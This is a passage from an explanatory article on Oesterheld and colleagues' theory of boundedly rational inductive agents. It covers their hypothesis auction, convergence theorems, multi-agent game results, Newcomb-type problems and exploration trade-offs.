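Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent can meet their standard by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has a balance of virtual money and bids the lower of its promise and that balance. The agent tests the highest bidder by following its recommendation, and uses the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so it loses money if the reward is less than the bid.

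A hypothesis that went broke through bad luck would never get another test, so the agent also gives every hypothesis a small allowance. One suitable rule gives hypothesis *i* an allowance of 1/(*n* · *i*²) in round *n*. Each hypothesis then receives an unlimited amount over time, but the total paid out per round falls to zero.

The simplified adversarial offer shows how this works with two hypotheses. The first recommends option 0 and promises 0.5, and the second recommends option 1 and promises 1. Both start with nothing, and the first wins the opening tie.

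| Round | Bid for option 0 | Bid for option 1 | Agent takes | Reward | Second hypothesis's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.46 | Option 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | Option 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 34 | 0.50 | Just over 0.50 | Option 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 249 | 0.50 | Just over 0.50 | Option 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 1,837 | 0.50 | Just over 0.50 | Option 1 | 0 | −4 |

Each test uses up the second hypothesis's whole balance, and its allowance keeps shrinking, so each wait for the next test is about seven times as long as the last. In the first 10,000 rounds, the agent takes option 1 only four times and gets an average reward of 0.4998, even though option 1 was worth 1 in the other 9,996 rounds.

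The proof that the auction meets the standard tracks how much money each hypothesis has. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, which becomes negligible per round. If the agent keeps rejecting a hypothesis that promises more, that hypothesis must be short of money. Its total allowance grows without limit, so its losses in tests must too, and its record therefore falls without limit.

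A simpler scheme would drop the promises and follow whichever hypothesis earned the highest average reward in its tests. Oesterheld and colleagues explain why this fails. Suppose the agent picks a number and receives it as a reward, choosing between 0.2 and 0.4 in odd rounds and between 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds. One hypothesis always picks the larger number, while another does so unless both numbers are above 0.5, in which case it picks the smaller. If the agent tests the first only in odd rounds and the second only in even rounds, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6. The agent then follows the second and averages 0.5, although following the first would average 0.65. Promises fix this because the first hypothesis promises 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even rounds, and keeps its promise whenever the agent tests it.

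The auction adds little to the computation needed to run the hypotheses. If each hypothesis takes on the order of *g*(*t*) steps in round *t*, the agent takes on the order of *g*(*t*) · *q*(*t*), where *q* can grow almost as slowly as the designer likes. If the hypotheses take *t*² steps, for example, *q*(*t*) could be log log *t*, which is still below 3 after a million rounds. The agent keeps *q* small by considering only a few hypotheses at first and slowly adding more.

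However, the agent must use somewhat more computation than its hypotheses. Otherwise, one of them could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis whenever its own estimate was lower, but could never test it, because it would never choose the recommended option.

By comparison, Filan recalled hearing that the published algorithm for logical induction takes doubly exponential time. Oesterheld thought the main reason was the search for prices that balance all the traders' orders, whereas an auction only has to find the highest bid. But a logical inductor can try out a new trader with little effect on prices by giving it a tiny budget, while an agent can only try out a hypothesis about what to do by taking the action it recommends.

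### Guaranteed and random rewards

Suppose that in every round *t*, some option pays at least *L*ₜ, and that a hypothesis can identify the option and calculate *L*ₜ within the time limit. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in the long run, the agent's average reward is then at least the average of *L*ₜ. The hypothesis that recommends this option and promises *L*ₜ is never wrong about the reward, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. An agent that can always decline to bet and keep its money therefore can't keep losing to Dutch books, or to the original adversarial offer.

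The theorem on random rewards extends the π example. A sequence of payoffs counts as random with means μₜ if no selection rule that runs within a set time limit can pick out an infinite series of rounds whose average payoff differs from their average mean. If an option's payoffs are random in this sense, the agent's average reward is at least the average of the means. To prove this, Oesterheld and colleagues consider a hypothesis that recommends the option and promises μₜ − ε. The hypothesis gains ε per test on average, so its record rises and the agent can't keep rejecting it. The agent's choice of test rounds is itself a selection rule, so the agent has to run within the same time limit. They prove a similar result for independent lotteries: the agent learns to do at least as well as the lottery with the highest expected reward.

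These guarantees apply only in the long run and on average. Oesterheld gave the example of an agent that repeatedly states the most it would pay for a ticket worth $1 if a coin lands heads. The agent learns to say 50 cents in nearly every round, but it also gives every other answer infinitely often, because it has to keep testing the hypotheses that recommend those answers.

### Two such agents in a game

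In game theory, a folk theorem is a result showing that a game has a very wide range of stable outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove one for two boundedly rational inductive agents. A player's maximin reward is the most it can guarantee itself with a single action, whatever the other player does. If both players average more than their maximin rewards under some joint pattern of play, then for any lists of hypotheses, there are two such agents whose play settles arbitrarily close to that pattern. Conversely, the theorem on guaranteed rewards implies that each player averages at least its maximin reward.

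In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, with the payoffs divided by 3 to keep them between 0 and 1, defecting guarantees a payoff of 1 in the original units. The theorem therefore allows mutual cooperation, which pays each player 2. It also allows both players to defect in 99% of rounds and cooperate in the rest, which pays each 1.01. A third possibility is that both cooperate in 60% of rounds and one defects alone in the other 40%, which pays the defector 2.40 and the other player 1.20. An opponent could obtain this last split by holding out for NicerBot++.

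The proof constructs suitable agents. To produce mutual cooperation, for example, both agents always estimate 1.5. In 98% of rounds they both cooperate, and neither counts the round as a test. In the remaining 2%, chosen at random, one agent tests an action while the other defects to minimize the tester's reward. If a hypothesis recommends defecting and promises 3, the agent testing it receives only 1, so the hypothesis's record falls by 2 with each test. The agents average 1.985 a round, which is above their estimate, so they meet both requirements.

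This construction exposes a weakness in the standard's definition of a test set. The agent decides which rounds count, so its tests can be completely unrepresentative. A hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 1.9 gets 0 in every test, and the agents reject it forever, although cooperating yielded 2 in 98% of rounds. The auction doesn't time its tests this way, and the theorem doesn't determine which outcome two auctions would reach.

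Oesterheld discussed that question with Filan. If two exact copies play each other, their auctions always have the same winner. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises a reward of 3 gets only 1, because the same hypothesis wins the other copy's auction and that copy defects too. A hypothesis that recommends cooperating gets 2, so the copies learn to cooperate. But if the agents differ slightly, a hypothesis might base its recommendation on something the other agent doesn't use, such as the value of a pixel in a camera image. It could then sometimes defect while the other agent cooperates, and mutual cooperation would break down.

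In Oesterheld's experiments, the agents generally learned to defect, though their hypotheses were simple and didn't try to coordinate across the two auctions. He was unsure whether cooperation could arise between agents that weren't exact copies of each other. Other versions of the paper prove that, under extra assumptions, the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing its action alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this equilibrium is mutual defection.

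### Which construction the agent ends up following

The theory doesn't require choosing a counterfactual construction, but its scoring rule favors some over others. A record compares the promised reward with what the agent received after taking the recommended action, as a conditional contract does. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that their agents generally act as evidential decision theory recommends. In the repeated Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, one-boxing always pays the promised $10, while two-boxing always pays $1 instead of the promised $11, so the agent learns to one-box.

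The result changes if the predictor is weaker than the hypotheses. In Agent Simulates Predictor, suppose a hypothesis can calculate the probability *q* that the predictor assigned to one-boxing, and that it recommends two-boxing and promises $1,000,000*q* + $1,000, again scaled to fit between 0 and 1. This promise is always accurate, so by the theorem on guaranteed rewards, the agent must do at least this well on average. It therefore learns to two-box, as does an agent that explores at random.

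The agent's behaviour in both problems matches conditional expectation, given what its hypotheses can compute before it chooses. An advocate of logical dependence would one-box in both. So the list of hypotheses partly determines which construction the agent appears to follow, and the agent can earn less when it has more computing power.

### One round at a time

The agent is designed to maximise only the current round's reward. If taking a blue box gives a high reward now but lowers rewards for the next 1,000 rounds, the agent still learns to take it. When time divides into separate episodes, this short-sightedness is easy to fix by treating each episode as one decision and letting hypotheses recommend whole policies.

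For a single unbroken history, Oesterheld suggested that hypotheses could promise the discounted total of all later rewards, and that the agent could pay each winner gradually as those rewards arrive. He hadn't analysed this in detail, and he saw a problem with long plans. A hypothesis with a good 100-step plan might not win all 100 auctions. If each step has a 1% chance of being interrupted by another hypothesis, the plan has only a 37% chance of finishing. The hypothesis must lower its promise to allow for this, which makes it less likely to win.

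The testing never ends, which would be dangerous in a world with traps, but the allowance limits how often the agent tests bad ideas. With the rule above, all hypotheses together receive about 16 units in the first 10,000 rounds. If leaving a button alone gives a reward of 0.5 and pressing it always gives 0, even an endless list of overoptimistic hypotheses could cause only about 33 presses in that time.

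A small allowance also delays good hypotheses. Suppose the tenth hypothesis on the list is the best, but a rival reliably bids 0.5. The tenth receives 0.01/*n* in round *n*, so it needs roughly 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save enough to outbid the rival. If the agent divides the allowance by √*n* instead of *n*, it needs only about 660 rounds. But total allowances over 10,000 rounds then rise from about 16 units to about 327, which raises the limit on average overestimation from 0.0016 to 0.033 per round. Oesterheld described the same trade-off between finding a good hypothesis quickly and wasting rounds on bad ones.

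*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which introduced the MUPI model, instead studies agents that look ahead and predict one another. Each agent uses a single Bayesian model to predict both its observations and its own actions. The agents converge to approximate equilibria of a new kind, defined for agents that are part of the world they predict. This result requires a "grain of truth", meaning roughly that each agent's initial beliefs give some probability to what is actually going on. The theorem on guaranteed rewards requires only a hypothesis that can identify an option and promise no more reward than the option gives, rather than a grain of truth about the environment as a whole.
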